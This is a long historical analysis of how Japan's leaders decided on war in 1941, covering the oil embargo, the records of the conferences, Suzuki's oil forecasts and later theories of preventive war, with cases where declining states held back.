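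Many Americans also had a low opinion of Japan's armed forces. The Japanese army had been unable to finish the war in China, and Soviet tanks and artillery had crushed it on the Manchurian border in 1939. Record and the historians he quotes emphasise that racial contempt contributed too. Stanley Hornbeck, a senior State Department adviser on East Asia, agreed with Acheson that Japan was weaker than it looked and would collapse under strong pressure. The administration also kept its main Pacific fleet in Hawaii and began sending long-range bombers to the Philippines, hoping to deter an attack.

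Others expected Japan to delay an attack rather than abandon the idea. In *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, written at the end of July, Bacon explained that the American government had kept selling oil to Japan for two years mainly to gain time to rearm. It had feared that an embargo would lead Japan to use force against British or Dutch territory. She thought this less likely now that Germany was fighting the Soviet Union, because Japan would be open to attack from all sides if it started a war in the Pacific. She limited her argument to the near future and did not claim that Japan would give up the Indies for good.

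The two American studies of Japan's oil in the spring had concluded that, if imports stopped, Japan's only option would be to occupy the Dutch East Indies. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in 1939 that people who expected sanctions to defeat Japan were ignoring its psychology. In August, however, Japan responded to the cut-off by proposing a summit between Roosevelt and its prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe. Ahn thinks this reassured American leaders that the pressure was working and would not lead to immediate war. The offer was weak evidence for that, since Japan had more than a year's oil in storage and could negotiate while preparing for war.

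### A date by which to fight

The naval ratio was due to worsen over three years, and Japan could have tried to adapt by building more ships, making peace in China or waiting to see how the war in Europe went. The embargo left much less time for any of these. It also threatened the kind of sudden drop in power that is most dangerous in Fearon's model, because without oil a fleet with 70 per cent of American strength would have been unable to leave port.

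If Japan used 32 million barrels a year and produced 7.5 million from sources it controlled, as *Time* estimated, it would have drawn about 2 million barrels a month from its stocks. After a year of waiting, it would have had about 30 million of its 54 million barrels left, little more than the navy's reserve, and rationing could only have delayed this.

Japan also had to act well before its oil ran out, because it could replace American oil only by conquering the Dutch East Indies, and it would need fuel to get there, fight off the British and American fleets, and bring the oil home. The Cabinet Planning Board warned that Japan would lose merchant ships faster than it could build them unless it immediately secured the sea and the air bases in the south.

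Roosevelt could stop the decline in Japan's oil stocks within days by releasing its frozen funds, whereas Russia could not remove the threat from its railways so quickly in 1914. But he could not credibly promise never to block the funds again, and Record argues that no Japanese statesman could accept living on whatever oil Washington chose to sell. Renewed sales would have replenished Japan's stocks for a time but left it just as dependent. By early September, the director of the planning board expected liquid fuel stocks to "reach bottom" by June or July 1942, even with strict controls on civilian use.

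## Japan's decision for war, September to December 1941

By September 1941 Japan's leaders knew roughly when their oil would run out, and for the next three months they met every few days to decide what to do. Ike (1967) translated the notes of these meetings into English in *Japan's Decision for War*. The collection covers 62 conferences, 57 of them Liaison Conferences, at which the main ministers met the heads of the army and navy. The most serious decisions then went to an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting in front of the Emperor, where the participants usually approved a text they had already agreed on.

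Nobody at these meetings could impose a decision. In the United States the president could settle a dispute between the services, but Japan's army and navy had separate and equal commands, and the Emperor had "the form but not the substance of power" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1959). A policy needed the consent of both services and the cabinet.

### The deadline of 6 September

The Imperial Conference of 6 September decided that Japan would keep negotiating with the United States while preparing for war. It was to finish preparing by about the end of October, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a summary by Japan's archive of historical records. The *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* set an earlier deadline for diplomacy. If by early October Japan saw no prospect of getting its demands met, it would "forthwith decide upon war".

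Admiral Osami Nagano made the military case in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*. He argued that Japan's stocks were shrinking every day while American preparations advanced rapidly, and that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it difficult to oppose the United States. He conceded that Japan could not conquer the United States or break its will to fight, and that even a great naval victory would not end the war, because the Americans would use their industry to fight a long one. He therefore argued that Japan should seize the resources of Southeast Asia at once and hold a position from which it could endure a long war. After that, he thought, the outcome would depend mostly on national strength and on events in the rest of the world.

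Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Cabinet Planning Board, forecast when liquid fuel would run out and warned that war would cut Japanese production to about half for a time, mainly because the armed forces would need the ships (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). He said that if the forces took the key points in the south within three or four months, oil, rubber, tin and aluminium ore would start to arrive after about six months, and Japan could make full use of them after two years.

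The Emperor questioned his chiefs of staff closely. According to Friar Musings' blog history *Momentum to War* (2026), Nagano admitted to the Emperor that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily. Nagano compared the country to a slowly worsening patient whom a dangerous operation might save. In making this comparison, he assumed that the patient would die without surgery. Japan was running out of oil, but the cause was a quarrel that diplomacy might still settle.

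On 24 September the two chiefs of staff asked the government to choose between peace and war by 15 October. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the American army after the war, reproduces their reasoning. The Soviet Union might attack in the north once winter ended, so Japan had to finish most of its southern operations by mid-March. That meant starting by mid-November, and troops needed several weeks to get into position. The history argues that this insistence on a date did more than anything else to force Japan towards war.

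### Konoe's summit and his fall

Konoe had been trying since August to meet Roosevelt. He apparently hoped to make concessions at the meeting that he could not get a conference in Tokyo to approve, and then to have the Emperor approve them before the army could object. Hull wanted the two governments to agree on the main points first, above all on China. On 2 October he replied by repeating four general principles, including respect for other countries' territory, and asking for a clearer commitment to withdraw troops. His reply left little hope of a summit.

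On 12 October Konoe called four ministers to his house. According to JACAR's summary of the army's record, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, said an agreement was still possible but would need concessions over the troops in China. The war minister, General Hideki Tojo, refused to make any. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, said the choice between peace and war was the prime minister's. Many naval officers doubted they could win, but Oikawa would not say so in front of the army, and without such a statement Konoe had no basis for overruling Tojo.

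Two days later Tojo told the cabinet that yielding to the Americans would destroy everything Japan had gained in China, endanger its puppet state in Manchuria and then undermine its rule in Korea. Konoe resigned. His plan for a summit might have failed anyway, since the army had just shown in private that it would not make the concessions an agreement required.

Tojo became prime minister and remained war minister. The Emperor's advisers thought only he could make the army obey, and they passed on the Emperor's wish that he set aside the decision of 6 September and start again.

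### The October review

Between 23 and 30 October the new government worked through a list of eleven questions. *Conclusions Reached After Study*, an appendix to the former officers' history, preserves most of the answers. The ministries and general staffs expected Germany to beat the Soviet Union, though they thought Soviet resistance would continue and Britain would hold out for a long time. They expected little direct help from Germany and Italy. They concluded that Japan could not fight only the Dutch, or only the Dutch and British, because the Americans would join in and their bases in the Philippines lay beside the sea route to the oil.

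The review favoured waiting until March 1942 on diplomatic grounds, since by then the Soviet Union would have moved more troops to Europe, Britain would be busy defending the Middle East and itself, and the United States might be having trouble at home. The general staffs replied that a delay would make an offensive "absolutely impossible". They reported that the Philippines and Malaya were gaining about 4,000 soldiers a month, and that eleven new air bases there would be ready early in the new year. The review settled on early December at the latest.

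Nobody knows how the high command answered the question about shipping losses. The compilers could not establish whether anyone finished the estimate, or whether someone presented it and then destroyed the report.

Suzuki presented an oil budget on 30 October. It started from a stock of 8.4 million tons and assumed that Japan would attack in December and capture the southern oilfields within four or five months.

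| | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New oil, in tons | 850,000 | 2,600,000 | 5,300,000 |
| Stock left at the end of the year, in tons | 2,550,000 | 150,000 | 700,000 |

The figures imply that Japan would use about 5 million tons of oil in the second year. At that rate, the 150,000 tons left at the end of the year would last eleven days. The loss of a few tankers or damage to a refinery would have eliminated that reserve. Suzuki thought that if Japan waited until March to attack, it would run out of oil in the middle of the second year.

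He also estimated that Japan would lose 800,000 to 1,000,000 tons of merchant shipping a year and could build about 600,000. By these estimates, the merchant fleet would shrink every year of the war, although he needed to keep at least 3 million tons for civilian trade.

### The three options of 1 November

The Liaison Conference of 1 November lasted about seventeen hours. Its members had to choose among three options: avoiding war and putting up with the hardship, deciding on war immediately, or preparing for war while continuing to negotiate.

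The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, and the new foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, argued for staying at peace. Kaya asked Nagano several times whether the navy could win if Japan did not go to war and the American fleet attacked three years later. Nagano said nobody could know. Kaya asked whether the Americans would attack at all, and Nagano did not know that either. Kaya and Togo thought an attack unlikely and saw no need to fight. When Kaya asked when Japan could fight and win, Nagano answered that the time was now and would not come again.

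Kaya had found the weakest point in the navy's argument, since a larger American fleet would not necessarily attack. Nagano replied that Japan should not count on an enemy staying away, though the oil shortage would have been a better answer.

*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* reproduces a statement by Shigetaro Shimada, the navy minister in Tojo's cabinet. He gave the navy a very good chance in the opening operations and against an American fleet that came to attack, but he had no confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. Although he preferred diplomacy, he thought that delay would only make the war harder if diplomacy was going to fail.

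The conference chose to prepare for war while continuing to negotiate. Japan would attack in early December unless it had an agreement by midnight on 30 November. Togo got the army to accept a last, more limited offer to the Americans only by hinting that he would resign, which would have brought down the cabinet. He and Kaya asked for a night to think about the conference's decision, then gave in.

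### The conference of 5 November and the last proposals

An Imperial Conference on 5 November confirmed the plan and approved two proposals, Plan A and Plan B. Under Plan A, which dealt with the whole dispute, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of making peace there, but would keep some in northern China, Mongolia and Hainan for a "necessary period". Under Plan B, which was meant as a truce, neither country would advance further by force in Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, and the United States would restore trade, supply oil and stop obstructing peace between Japan and China. In return, Japan would, if necessary, move its troops from southern to northern Indochina.

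Togo told the conference that he saw little hope for either plan. Suzuki argued that without war Japan could not make enough synthetic oil and other goods to maintain itself, and that after the autumn it would be too weak to resist and would have to submit. He said that with the southern resources, its prospects of sustaining a long war were excellent. This was much more optimistic than his assessment six days earlier, when he had presented an eleven-day margin.

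General Hajime Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, reported that garrisons had grown about eightfold in Malaya and about fourfold in the Philippines since the war in Europe began. He expected to conquer the Philippines in 53 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150. Tojo admitted that a long war would not be to Japan's advantage, but he feared that if Japan did nothing it would become a third-class nation within two or three years.

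Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, usually asked questions on the Emperor's behalf. He wondered whether the United States might make peace with Germany to fight Japan, which would leave Japan isolated, but he still supported the plan.

### The American note and the decision of 1 December

The Americans did not accept Plan A. After receiving Plan B on 20 November, Hull drafted a three-month truce that would have let Japan buy limited amounts of oil for civilian use. China objected strongly, Britain was uneasy, and reports arrived that Japanese troopships were moving south. Hull dropped the proposal and on 26 November handed over a statement of general terms.

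In the *Outline of Proposed Basis for Agreement Between the United States and Japan* (1941), known as the Hull note, the United States asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and to support no Chinese government except Chiang Kai-shek's. In return, it offered to unfreeze Japanese funds and negotiate a trade agreement. Hull's staff had marked the note "tentative and without commitment", and it set no deadline, but Japan had only four days left before its own deadline for reaching an agreement. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled that the severity of the terms dumbfounded everyone at the Liaison Conference on 27 November. The six aircraft carriers bound for Hawaii had left their anchorage in northern Japan before the note reached Tokyo, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

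On 29 November the government explained its position to the former prime ministers. Tojo's testimony in *Appendix No 4* confirms that nobody from the high command came to answer their questions. Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, who had been prime minister in 1940, warned the government not to bring on sudden ruin by trying to avoid a gradual decline. He and the other doubters had no power to stop the decision.

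The Imperial Conference of 1 December approved war, with the Emperor silent throughout. Hara asked whether the American demand that Japan withdraw from China included Manchuria. Togo said that the United States had recognised Manchuria's position in April and that nobody had discussed it since, but he believed the demand included it. The answer mattered because Tojo had argued for refusing on the grounds that Japan would lose Manchuria and Korea after China. No one proposed asking Washington. Hara then gave his consent. He thought that early victories were certain and that a long war would be extremely difficult, but that another concession would give up everything Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894.

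American officials expected Japan to attack, but not at Pearl Harbor. *G-2 Estimate, Far Eastern Situation* (1941), an army intelligence paper of 2 November, judged Japan reluctant to fight the United States but under political and economic pressure to act. Later that month, the Chief of Naval Operations warned of a surprise attack on the Philippines in a message published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Officials knew from decoded diplomatic messages that Japan's deadline had moved to 29 November. The Japanese navy did not send its plans for Hawaii in the diplomatic code, and the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December surprised Washington.

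### How Japan hoped to end the war

*Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States* sets out the navy's plan to destroy Allied forces in the western Pacific, take the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and hold a ring of islands around them. When the American fleet came to break through, aircraft and submarines would wear it down and the battle fleet would then destroy it. No Japanese planner proposed to invade the United States.

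Yamamoto added the attack on Hawaii to stop the American fleet from interfering while Japan conquered the south. In secret war games in September, officers estimated an even chance of finding the main American fleet in Hawaiian waters. If the surprise worked, they expected to sink about two thirds of the battleships and other large warships at anchor and to lose two or three of their own carriers. The Naval General Staff resisted because it wanted the carriers for the southern operations. It agreed in principle after the army moved aircraft from Manchuria to support the landings in Malaya, but Nagano did not release all six carriers until 3 November.

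On 13 November, eight days after the Imperial Conference had set the date for attacking, a Liaison Conference approved the plan for ending the war. Germany and Italy were to help defeat Britain, which would take away the American will to continue. Japan would meanwhile cut off the supply of rubber and tin to the United States and use propaganda to persuade Americans that the war was pointless. The plan listed several occasions for seeking peace: the completion of the southern conquests, the surrender of Chiang Kai-shek, the fall of Britain, and the end of the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Japan would ask neutral states and the Vatican to help, and might offer tin and rubber as part of the settlement.

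Japan controlled almost none of these events apart from the southern conquests. It had already spent four years trying to make Chiang surrender, and the other events depended on Germany. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, notes that army and navy planners predicted a long total war before it started, but they prepared thoroughly only for its first five months.

The attack on Pearl Harbor also made a compromise peace much less likely, because such a peace depended on Americans deciding that the war was not worth fighting. An attack on the Dutch and British alone might have left Americans divided. In August 1941 the House of Representatives had extended the military draft by a single vote. The October review was probably right that the United States would have fought in the end, and by early December Roosevelt had privately promised Britain his support. But he would have had to persuade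 Congress to go to war over European colonies.

### Studies that predicted defeat

The government founded the Total War Research Institute in October 1940 to train promising people in their thirties from the ministries, the armed forces and private firms. In the summer of 1941 the trainees formed a mock cabinet. Each played the minister for his own field and used data from his own office. Their instructors gave them a scenario in which Japan took the oil of the Indies by force. According to the journalist Naoki Inose, who interviewed the survivors for a 1983 book, the mock cabinet calculated that Japan would lose about 1.2 million tons of merchant shipping a year and build half as much. Japan could take the oil but would soon be unable to carry it home. In August the mock cabinet concluded that Japan would win the first battles, lose a long war, and finally have to fight the Soviet Union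 as well.

They presented this to Konoe's cabinet at the end of August. In Inose's account, Tojo praised their work but called it a desk exercise. He said that real wars did not go according to plan, and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without expecting to. He told them not to talk about it. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* adds that the institute only did research and had no role in advising the government.

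In the other study, Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru of the Army Ministry recruited academic economists from early 1940 to estimate how long each great power could sustain a war. They compared manpower, raw materials, industry and transport, and looked for the shortage that would limit each country first. One team, under the economist Hiromi Arisawa, found that Britain could not support a long war alone, but that American production would more than cover the gap. It identified the Atlantic shipping that carried the supplies as Britain's weak point. The team studying Germany judged that German economic strength was at its peak in 1941 and would decline from 1942 unless Germany quickly gained the Soviet Union's labour and resources.

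Arisawa recalled long afterwards that Sugiyama found no fault with the method but objected that the conclusion went against national policy, and ordered every copy burned. Even if he gave that order, some copies survived. Makino (2014) published the full text of the conclusion on Germany in *Report on German Economic Capacity for War by the Akimaru Agency*.

The economists' findings were less of a warning than Arisawa's story suggests. They were conditional, so an officer who already expected Germany to beat the Soviet Union quickly and sink Britain's shipping could read them as support for the alliance. An office within the Army Ministry could hardly have written that the army's policy was hopeless.

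Many of the leaders already believed what both studies showed, that Japan would lose a long war. At a joint staff conference in October, Admiral Shigeru Fukudome forecast that Japan would have no merchant shipping capacity left by the third year of a war, and Nagano passed on Yamamoto's view that Japan had little chance and should not fight. Friar Musings' *October 1941* (2026), which recounts this, observes that the men who had such doubts did not voice them in the councils that made the decision. Shimada came close to doing so on 1 November, but it made no difference. The studies also did not examine what would happen to Japan if it did not go to war. For someone who believed, like Suzuki, that the alternative was surrender, proof that war would probably fail was not enough reason to reject it.

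### Why choose a war with such poor odds?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by HistoryNet, judges that Japan's decision "appears to have been rational" in the usual sense of choosing the best means to consistent ends. He rejects the presumption that it was irrational, which Record calls natural given how far American industry outclassed Japan's. HistoryNet lists Japan's options as economic ruin, giving in to the American demand to leave China, or war with a much stronger enemy.

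Sagan's argument depends on how bad the other options looked to Japanese leaders. Suppose keeping the empire is worth 10 and losing the war is worth 0. If leaving China is worth 4, war makes sense only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent, but if leaving is worth 1, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. Japanese leaders gave no such numbers, but Hara and Tojo described concession in terms that put it close to defeat. Sagan's account therefore explains the choice well if their values are taken as given, but it does less to explain why they valued withdrawal so little, or why nobody seriously compared it with the consequences of losing. Levy suggests part of an answer, treating the attack as a good example of leaders taking larger risks because they expect to lose anyway.

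Copeland argues that a state that depends on foreign supplies has good reason to stay at peace while it expects to keep buying them, and to fight once it expects to be cut off. This explains the timing of Japan's decision and the choice of the Dutch East Indies as the main prize. It explains less well why Japan refused the terms in Hull's note. The note offered to restore trade, and the Japanese government would at least have asked what the offer included if access to oil had been its overriding aim. Copeland could answer that the United States might have stopped the oil again later, since American promises, like those in Fearon's model, could not be enforced. But Plan B also relied on an American promise to sell oil, so the Japanese government was willing to accept one on other terms.

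Japan would not accept the terms concerning China. The army had been fighting there for four years, and withdrawing would have meant admitting that the effort had been wasted. This explains why Konoe fell and why Plan A left troops in the north. But it does not by itself explain why Japan attacked the United States, since without the embargo the army could have kept fighting in China. The refusal was also only partial, because Plan A would have removed most of the troops within two years.

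Barnhart's emphasis on the rivalry between the army and navy is most useful for explaining Oikawa's silence on 12 October. The navy had used the American threat to claim money and steel for more than thirty years, so it could not easily say that it was unable to fight the United States. The army would not give up China over a weakness that the navy refused to admit. Rivalry does not explain well why civilians such as Togo and Kaya gave way, and it had existed for decades without producing a war with the United States.

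These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements over them suggest. Japan's refusal to leave China ruled out the agreement that would have restored its oil supply, and its shrinking stocks then forced a decision within months. The separate commands made it hard for anyone to say openly that Japan could not win the resulting war. The refusal seems the most important of the three, because a government willing to leave China would have had no deadline.

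### How the forecasts turned out

The army finished two of its three campaigns faster than it had promised. Singapore fell after about 70 days instead of 100, and the Dutch on Java surrendered after about 90 instead of 150. The last large American garrison in the Philippines, on Corregidor, held out for 150 days, almost three times the estimate, but could not interfere with the other campaigns.

Japan also judged American production well. The United States commissioned about fifteen fast aircraft carriers in 1943, and at the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944 it had fifteen carriers to Japan's nine and about twice as many carrier aircraft. The Japanese navy's forecast of American aircraft output was even closer. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* gives the forecast as 47,900 aircraft for 1942 and 85,000 for 1943, and American factories built about 47,800 and 85,900.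 The match is so close that the officers who compiled the record after the war may have had the real figures.

Suzuki underestimated how much oil the captured fields would produce and greatly overestimated Japan's ability to ship it home. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied Japan's economy after the war, the fields produced about 26 million barrels in 1942 and 50 million in 1943. Japan brought home about 10 million barrels in 1942, more than Suzuki had expected, and between 14 and 15 million in 1943. For 1944 he had budgeted for well over 30 million barrels of new oil, including home production, but only about 5 million arrived because American submarines were sinking the tankers.

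Japan lost about 1.1 million tons of merchant shipping in 1942, 1.8 million in 1943 and nearly 4 million in 1944. Its shipyards built about 1.7 million tons in 1944, far more than Suzuki had estimated, but not enough to replace the losses. The mock cabinet's estimate of 1.2 million tons lost a year was nearly right for 1942 and much too low after that, but its conclusion about the oil was correct.

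The forecast about Germany failed first. The October review described the German army as on the outskirts of Moscow and the Soviet Union as close to collapse. On 5 December, with the Japanese carriers already crossing the Pacific, the Soviet army began a counter-offensive that drove the Germans back from the city. Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December, as the review had predicted, but it never came close to inflicting the defeat on Britain that Japan's plan for peace required. The Japanese had estimated their enemy's strength fairly accurately, but they had much less evidence for the German success and American weariness on which the plan depended.

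### What waiting or leaving China would have cost

Waiting until March would have used up perhaps 8 million barrels of Japan's oil and given the Allies time to strengthen Malaya and the Philippines. The general staffs may have been right that the conquest would then have been much harder. But by March Japan's leaders would have known that Germany had failed to take Moscow and faced a long war in the east, and they would have lost one of their main reasons for thinking the United States might settle. The truce Hull abandoned would have lasted about as long and supplied Japan with some oil.

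Waiting would have helped only if Japan's leaders were prepared to use the time to reach an agreement. If they still refused to leave China in March, they would have faced the same choice with less fuel. Suzuki and Nagano were right about that, which is why the argument against delay was so effective in a government that had already ruled out the American terms.

Leaving China would have been hard for Japan. It had lost well over 100,000 soldiers there, and the army's political position rested partly on the war. Officers had murdered the prime minister in 1932 and tried to seize Tokyo in 1936, so a government that ordered a withdrawal could expect violence at home. The United States might also have made demands about Manchuria next.

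The war killed about three million Japanese and many millions more people across Asia. Japan lost China, Manchuria, Korea, Taiwan and every other territory it had taken since 1894, which was everything Hara had feared a concession would put at risk. After 1945 it bought its oil abroad and grew rich without an empire. Leaders in 1941 could not have known that the United States would later keep its markets open to Japan. But several expected to lose a long war, and the records contain no attempt to compare the consequences of that defeat with those of withdrawing.

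## States that let a window close without war

Historians pick out cases like Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 because war followed, so these cases cannot show how often a closing window leads to war. Anyone who starts from a war and looks back for now-or-never arguments will usually find some. Van Evera quotes such arguments from more than a dozen wars since 1740, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's conclusion that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Such lists leave out governments that expected a similar decline and stayed at peace.

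Suppose that 200 windows closed and 20 of them led to war. A historian who studied only the 20 wars would find a closing window behind every one, though 90 percent of the windows had closed peacefully. The 180 peaceful cases are hard to find because a government that decides against war seldom leaves records like the notes of the Japanese conferences, and often nobody proposes war in the first place. Some windows never open, because a state that expects to be attacked if it arms quickly may decide not to arm.

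An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that declining states have mostly responded by strengthening themselves, for example by buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. Some have accepted their decline. Levy notes that Britain did so when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

### Germany in 1905

Germany had a better chance of beating Russia and France in 1905 than it ever had again, because the Russian army was in no condition to help France. Schlieffen and others wanted to use that chance. According to Van Evera's *Militarism* (2001), German officers pressed civilian leaders for war in 1905, 1909 and 1912, but did not succeed until 1914.

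The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, wanted a diplomatic victory over France in their dispute about Morocco. In June 1905 German pressure helped force out the French foreign minister, so threats seemed to be working without a war. At the end of the year the Kaiser wrote to Bülow that he did not want to fight yet, because the army was changing its artillery, Germany had no alliance with the Ottoman Empire, and he wanted to crush the Socialists at home before sending soldiers abroad.

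Germany also had less to fear from Russia in 1905 than it did later. Levy points out that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival can have less motive for preventive war, because the rival poses no immediate threat. Nobody in Berlin could yet name a year by which Russia would be too strong, whereas the General Staff later named 1917.

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined whether states attack when they have such a window. He wrote while Americans were arguing over whether Soviet missiles had opened a window of vulnerability for the United States, and he doubted that a military advantage is usually enough to make a government attack. Levy objects that Lebow's comparison deals more with states that were ahead than with states that expected to fall behind. The objection applies well to 1905, because Germany's restraint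 that year shows that a government may pass up a good opportunity, but not what it will do once it has a deadline for acting.

### Britain, France and German rearmament

Britain and France had a clear lead over Germany in the early 1930s and lost it within a few years. By Van Evera's figures, together they spent about six times as much as Germany on defence in 1930 and twice as much in 1933. Germany overtook them in 1935, and in 1937 and 1938 it spent twice as much as both combined. Hitler gave speeches about peace while Germany was still weak. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked during those years.

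In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that treaties required Germany to keep demilitarised. Britain and France did not use force. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war, contrary to the usual view that they were naive about Hitler. On this account, the British believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour but that their own rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

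Moltke and the British ministers both expected a war, but Moltke wanted it soon because he thought Germany's odds were falling, while the British wanted to delay it because they thought theirs would improve. According to Levy, the critical factor in British policy was this expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary. The British may have been too pessimistic about their position in 1936, since Germany had been outspending them for only about a year, and it takes longer than that to turn money into trained divisions and squadrons.

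The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy summarises, argues that British and French leaders also feared that even a successful war in 1936 would divide their own countries and leave an unstable peace that few people thought legitimate. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had not even campaigned for faster rearmament, because he was sure it would lose him the election. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, quotes him asking the House of Commons whether anyone thought "this pacific democracy would have rallied to that cry".

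Waiting carried a risk that British leaders could not control, because British and French rearmament gave Hitler a closing window of his own. In August 1939 he told his generals that conditions for war were better than they would be in two or three years, and he invaded Poland ten days later.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some American officers and public figures called for an attack before the Soviets could build an arsenal. But in mid-1948 the United States had only about fifty bombs, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe in a war. A 1949 military study concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. In September 1950 President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive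 war, and the Air Force suspended the general in charge of its war college for advocating it.

American superiority was greater a few years later. After the Korean War began in June 1950, defence spending rose from $13.1 billion that year to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6 to 12.8 per cent of national output. President Dwight Eisenhower knew this lead would not last. In a September 1953 note to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he wondered whether duty to future generations required America "to initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate".

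He did not pursue the idea, and Van Evera gives several reasons why the government didn't either. American leaders thought a war would be very costly and that their allies would disapprove. Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death in March 1953, which persuaded some of these leaders that war was not inevitable. They also expected the United States to fall from superiority to parity, not to inferiority. Parity was unpleasant, but much less so than the destruction Moltke predicted for Germany or the surrender Suzuki predicted for Japan.

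The strategist Bernard Brodie doubted that politicians gamble on distant gains. He also thought the American public would back really bold action only out of great anger or fright. In a passage that Levy quotes, he adds that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not be frightening enough.

### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

American officials considered a much smaller attack when they learned that China was close to testing a nuclear weapon. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet Union and China had quarrelled bitterly by then, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

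In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the case for bombing China's nuclear facilities. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify the risks of an attack. The United States would still have overwhelming nuclear superiority, and China would probably be cautious for fear of retaliation. American intelligence might not have found every important site, and China could rebuild what the bombers destroyed, so an attack might delay a Chinese bomb by only a few years.

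President Lyndon Johnson met his senior advisers on 15 September 1964. They preferred to let China test its first nuclear bomb rather than attack its nuclear sites without provocation, though they were willing to consider striking them if war with China broke out for some other reason. They also agreed to sound out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but he was no more interested than Khrushchev had been. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

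China crossed a sharp military threshold that day, the kind of change Levy thinks most likely to provoke a limited strike. The American government accepted this because it was already deterring the Soviet Union, which had many bombs, and believed it could also deter China, which would have only a few. The September meeting also took place seven weeks before an election in which Johnson was presenting his opponent as reckless.

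### Do democracies hold back more often?

Apart from Germany in 1905, these cases of restraint all involve democracies. Schweller argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has ever started one. On his account, democracies accommodate the rising state, form defensive alliances or build up their own strength.

Levy thinks Schweller's claim is too strong and prefers to say that democracies are more constrained. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 largely to act before Czech arms could strengthen it, though Israel also had other motives, so whether the war was preventive is debatable. Schweller defends his claim partly by limiting it to wars against strong opponents, since he accepts that democratic opinion is less of an obstacle to attacking a weak one.

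Elections may make restraint more likely, but authoritarian governments have often let their rivals grow too. Van Evera notes that Prussian and German officers pushed Bismarck for preventive wars almost continually during his 28 years in power, and he usually refused. Schweller himself mentions that Napoleon III's France stood by in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany.

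### Van Evera's three tests

The most direct way to find out whether windows cause war would be to measure them across history and see whether war is more common where they are larger. Van Evera acknowledges this but says collecting the data would take a massive effort. In *Causes of War* he instead tests whether governments think and behave as we would expect if windows matter.

He makes four predictions. States that face a large shift in power should be more inclined than others to attack, take diplomatic risks, distrust agreements and rush negotiations, while rising states should hide their grievances. The same state should do these things more when its window is larger. Its leaders should explain their policies by pointing to the shift, and leaders who see a larger window should want tougher policies.

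He finds that Japan in 1940 and 1941 fits the first three predictions. Its leaders moved from limited aggression in Asia to war with the United States as their window grew, and they gave decline as the reason. He thinks no other theory explains their haste. He suggests that a delay until the spring of 1942 might have prevented the war, because by then a German victory looked doubtful. He also claims that Japan's leaders never seriously discussed their chances of winning at the conferences. This is slightly overstated, since Kaya asked about them repeatedly on 1 November, though he got no useful answer.

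Van Evera compares windows with Hitler's ideology as explanations for Germany's actions from 1933 to 1945. Hitler wanted to destroy the Jews and Soviet communism and to take land in the east, so ideology predicts the murder of the Jews better than windows do, and both predict the invasion of the Soviet Union. But Van Evera argues that only windows predict the attacks on France, Britain and the United States. In November 1939, for example, Hitler said that Germany's advantage over France and Britain might be gone in six months, and that the Soviet army was for the moment too weak to attack him from behind.

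The evidence about timing is good, but it is less clear how much windows mattered compared with ideology. Van Evera quotes Hitler's view that Germany should destroy France as a means to expansion elsewhere, so a war with France was part of the ideological programme. Van Evera also says that Hitler relied on window arguments to win over sceptical generals, some of whom had plotted against him in 1938. Arguments a leader uses to persuade reluctant officers are weaker evidence of his motives than what he tells people who already agree with him.

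The United States from 1950 to 1954 is the most informative of the three cases because it did not end in war. Drawing on Trachtenberg's research, Van Evera finds that American policy closely followed the military balance. In 1950 and 1951, when officials thought the country was weak but gaining strength, they planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union cut off or attacked West Berlin. From 1952 they planned to send forces to reopen the roads and to fight a general war if the city was attacked. They also became bolder in Korea and Indochina. Officials who saw a larger advantage wanted tougher policies, consistent with his fourth prediction, and Soviet policy became more cautious as the American advantage grew.

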